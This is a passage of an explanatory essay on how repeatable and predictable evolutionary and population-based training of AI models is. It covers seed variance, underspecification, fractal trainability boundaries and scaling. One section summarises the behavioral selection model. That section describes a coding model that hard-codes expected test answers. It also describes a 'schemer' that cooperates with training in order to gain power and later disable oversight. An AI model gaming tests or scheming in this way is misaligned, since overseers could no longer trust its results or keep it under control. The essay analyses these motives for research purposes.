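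D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, compared with less than 5% in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

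Researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

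A much larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million other images, was more accurate but still underspecified. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images, 0.8 on pixelated ones and 1.9 on images with reduced contrast.

Language models differed in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. A separate test used sentences whose wording made the right answer clear, but a model could also rely on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's answers and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

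Suppose an outer loop had picked the most accurate of the 50 image classifiers. Ordinary accuracy hardly predicts accuracy on pixelated images, so the winner would be close to a random draw in how well it handled them, just as a classifier from a single run is. Ties in fitness therefore don't make an evolved model any less predictable than an ordinary one.

Evolution would widen the gap only through some other effect, and there are at least two candidates. Evolutionary searches vary the settings as well as the seeds, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that choices such as the learning-rate schedule can change behaviour without changing the test score. Selection can also favour behaviour that gradient training ignores, as it did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how much either effect adds, which would require comparing many evolved models with many ordinary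 ones on the same unfamiliar tests.

### Recent evidence from repeated runs

In more recent work, scores on familiar data also vary little between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five runs of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, produced almost as much variation as changing both.

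Training runs that perform almost identically on familiar data can differ much more on unfamiliar data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech-recognition model trained with six seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they spanned 8.57 points. All six runs started from the same weights, so the differences came only from the order of the data and dropout.

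Scores on a fixed benchmark can vary more between training runs than the usual error bars suggest, because those bars normally reflect only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variance from training was about twice the variance from the limited number of questions. If researchers compare one evolved model with one ordinary model, a difference of that size may have nothing to do with the evolutionary search.

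Larger models may be more predictable, however. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much language models' next-word probabilities differed between seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never fully did. Experiments on small models may therefore exaggerate how much large ones vary. But the measure is an average over ordinary text, and the models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so the result doesn't rule out large differences in unusual situations.

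### How populations can make results steadier

Selection can make scores more repeatable because it rescues runs that go wrong, as it did when Xu and colleagues began with poor settings. If a learner crashed or produced no new score for a few hours, their software also made it copy another learner or change its settings.

A further experiment on the Nemotron tasks separates the effect of varied settings from that of the population. Xu and colleagues randomly altered the starting settings of five of the eight learners. From the same starting settings, they trained all eight independently in one run and with the full population method in another. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the learners with the highest and lowest validation scores.

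| Training after the initial changes | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| Population-based | 62.0 | 60.9 |

Varying the settings alone left a gap of 23 points, while adding copying and further mutation reduced it to about one. A second run of the whole population had nearly the same average as the first, although its learner with the highest validation score did two points worse. Evolution strategies also gave steadier rewards than GRPO in a small test by Qiu and colleagues. These results are encouraging about how predictable scores are, but they don't show whether repeated searches would produce models that behave alike.

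Selection could also make behaviour more predictable, but only behaviour that somebody has thought to measure and include in the fitness score. Suppose the outer loop had also scored the 50 image classifiers on pixelated images. If their results were roughly normally distributed, the best of the 50 would score about 25% on average, compared with 20% for a typical one. Choosing it would lose little accuracy on ordinary images, since all 50 were about equally accurate there.

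### Why agreement within a population can mislead

When every member of a population behaves the same way, that doesn't show the search would always lead to that behavior, because the members are usually closely related. In the eight-learner puzzle run, Xu and colleagues recorded 82 replacements, about ten per learner.

Suppose half of all searches would end with driving programs that swerve on snow. The chance that the winners of eight independent searches all swerve would be 1 in 256. But if the eight members of one population had all recently copied the same ancestor, they would probably behave the same way, so the chance that all eight swerve would be close to 1 in 2.

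A standard formula shows how little the extra members add. If n members have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. For eight members with a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1, so the population tells us hardly more than a single run.

In the BERT experiment, models that D'Amour and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, so testing 20 versions of only one copy would have underestimated the range. Repeated populations can have the same problem. Both Nemotron populations started from the same pretrained Qwen model, so we can't tell from them what would have happened with a different one.

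### The edge between success and failure

Whether small runs can forecast large ones depends partly on how smoothly the results change with the settings. For the one-weight network at the beginning, training converges at any learning rate below 1 and diverges at any rate above it. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found a far more complicated boundary between convergence and divergence for a network with just 272 weights.

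Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave a network's two layers separate learning rates and trained it at every point on a grid of the two rates. Each grid had 4,096 points per side, or nearly 17 million training runs, all with the same starting weights and data. He coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged, then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. New detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten, which makes the boundary a fractal. Close to it, a change in the tenth decimal place of a learning rate can determine whether training converges.

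The boundary was fractal in all six of his set-ups, which included different kinds of network and training on small random batches. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) found a similar irregular boundary around a region of stable training for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, although this one had only about 96,000 weights.

One possible cause is unevenness in the loss. The loss of the one-weight network is a smooth bowl. According to *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), adding small ripples to a simple loss can make the boundary fractal, but only if they are large enough that the loss is no longer bowl-shaped throughout.

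Most settings are too far from the boundary for this to matter. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal, such as where the first layer's learning rate is so low that it barely trains. But he says the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, so a search for high scores tends to move towards it. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.9 still works, but a mutation that multiplies it by 1.2 gives 1.08, and training diverges. A population can replace the failed learner with a copy of one that is still training well, whereas a single large run would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

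### Simpler patterns near good settings

Results can be quite regular near the best hyperparameter settings. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three cases: a language model with 33 million weights, a text classifier and an image classifier. Near the best settings, the average loss followed a quadratic curve, like the bottom of a bowl, and differences between seeds added normally distributed noise. This region covered between a third and a half of the range they searched.

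That regularity makes it possible to forecast how much more searching would help. Ignoring the noise, the chance that a random choice of settings gives a loss of y or lower is proportional to

(y − y\*)^(γ/2)

Here y\* is the lowest average loss that any settings can give, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, excluding those that make no difference. If γ is 2, halving the remaining gap to y\* halves the chance of success, so random search needs about twice as many trials. If γ is 6, it needs about eight times as many. Lourie and colleagues fitted the full formula, including noise, to 48 of the 1,024 runs in each case. The fit gave much narrower confidence bands for the rest of the search than a method without the formula.

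Lourie and colleagues' result is compatible with the fractal boundary between successful and failed training. Sohl-Dickstein examined that boundary with the seed fixed, while Lourie and colleagues studied scores over a wide area where training succeeds.

The formula may not carry over to population-based training, because it assumes independent trials with settings chosen in advance. It also predicts only the results of further searching with the same model, not a larger one.

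### From small models to large ones

Developers can rarely afford an extensive search on a full-size model, so they look for settings that work across model sizes. µTransfer, a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues, lets them tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a larger one. Lourie and colleagues point out that it covers only some of the choices. Developers also have to choose the mix of training data, the architecture and the measures against overfitting.

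Results from evolutionary search on small models only sometimes hold for larger ones. In the search for the Lion optimiser, gains in fitness on small models often failed to carry over to larger models. The advantage of population-based training on the Nemotron tasks carried over from four billion weights to nine billion, but the largest current models are far bigger.

Behaviour is probably harder to forecast than scores. A small trial can miss behaviour that depends on population size, such as the cooperation that Krueger and colleagues saw mainly in large populations.

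### Predicting motives from what training rewards

Another approach is to work out which motives a training process would favour. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025, and one of them explained it further in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. In this model, "cognitive patterns" are whatever inside an AI system drives its choices. Some patterns lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns, and the ones that do this most effectively should have the most influence on how the system behaves once people are using it.

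Take a coding model that passes its tests by writing the expected answers directly into the program. The follow-up post describes three kinds of motive that could lead to this:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or wants training to keep it.
- A schemer has some long-term goal and cooperates with training so that it can gain power later.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as getting particular tests to pass.

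The argument from ties in fitness also applies to motives, since all three would produce the same behaviour in training and receive the same reward. After deployment, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge would be unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently.

The model is most useful for ruling out motives, because one that regularly reduces reward should not last. It can also show why the outer loop matters. Applying the model only to the gradient training in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma would lead to a prediction of defection, which would often be wrong for large populations. But the model doesn't predict whether gradient training or selection will have the stronger effect.

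When several motives earn the same reward, the model doesn't predict which one a system will learn without further assumptions, for example about which is easiest to learn. The follow-up post describes the model as quite predictive, but supports this with reasoning and a comparison with human motives, not with experiments. It also says the model leaves out how a system might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could be the most important influence. For now, the model is more useful for suggesting which motives to test for than for predicting which one a system will have.

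### Matching the check to the question

To find out how repeatable a search is, researchers have to repeat all of it, with new seeds and no copying between repeats, and compare the winners' scores and behaviour. Each of Xu and colleagues' eight-learner runs on Nemotron had a budget of 2,112 GPU-hours, so ten would take more than 21,000. Even with ten repeats, if none of the winners swerves on snow, the true share of searches that produce swerving programs could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

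Replaying the hyperparameter schedule from the winning network's lineage, as Dalibard and Jaderberg did on ImageNet, can help explain where a behaviour came from. If most networks trained with new seeds show the same behaviour, the schedule is probably enough to produce it. If few do, the original starting weights or chance during training probably mattered. Xu and colleagues' software also keeps earlier checkpoints, so researchers could restart training just before a particular mutation and leave it out.

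The most relevant check for someone who plans to use one particular model is a set of behavioural tests that played no part in selecting it. Another search might have produced a different model, but that doesn't matter to them as long as this one behaves well. D'Amour and colleagues stress that the results of such tests apply to an individual trained model, not to its architecture or training method. If a developer runs the search again, even with identical settings, the newly selected model needs its own tests.

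Researchers can test whether small runs help predict large ones by running the search at several sizes and writing down a prediction for the next size before starting it. They should predict behaviour as well as scores, because a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other. They would also need to vary model size and population size separately to find out which caused a wrong prediction.
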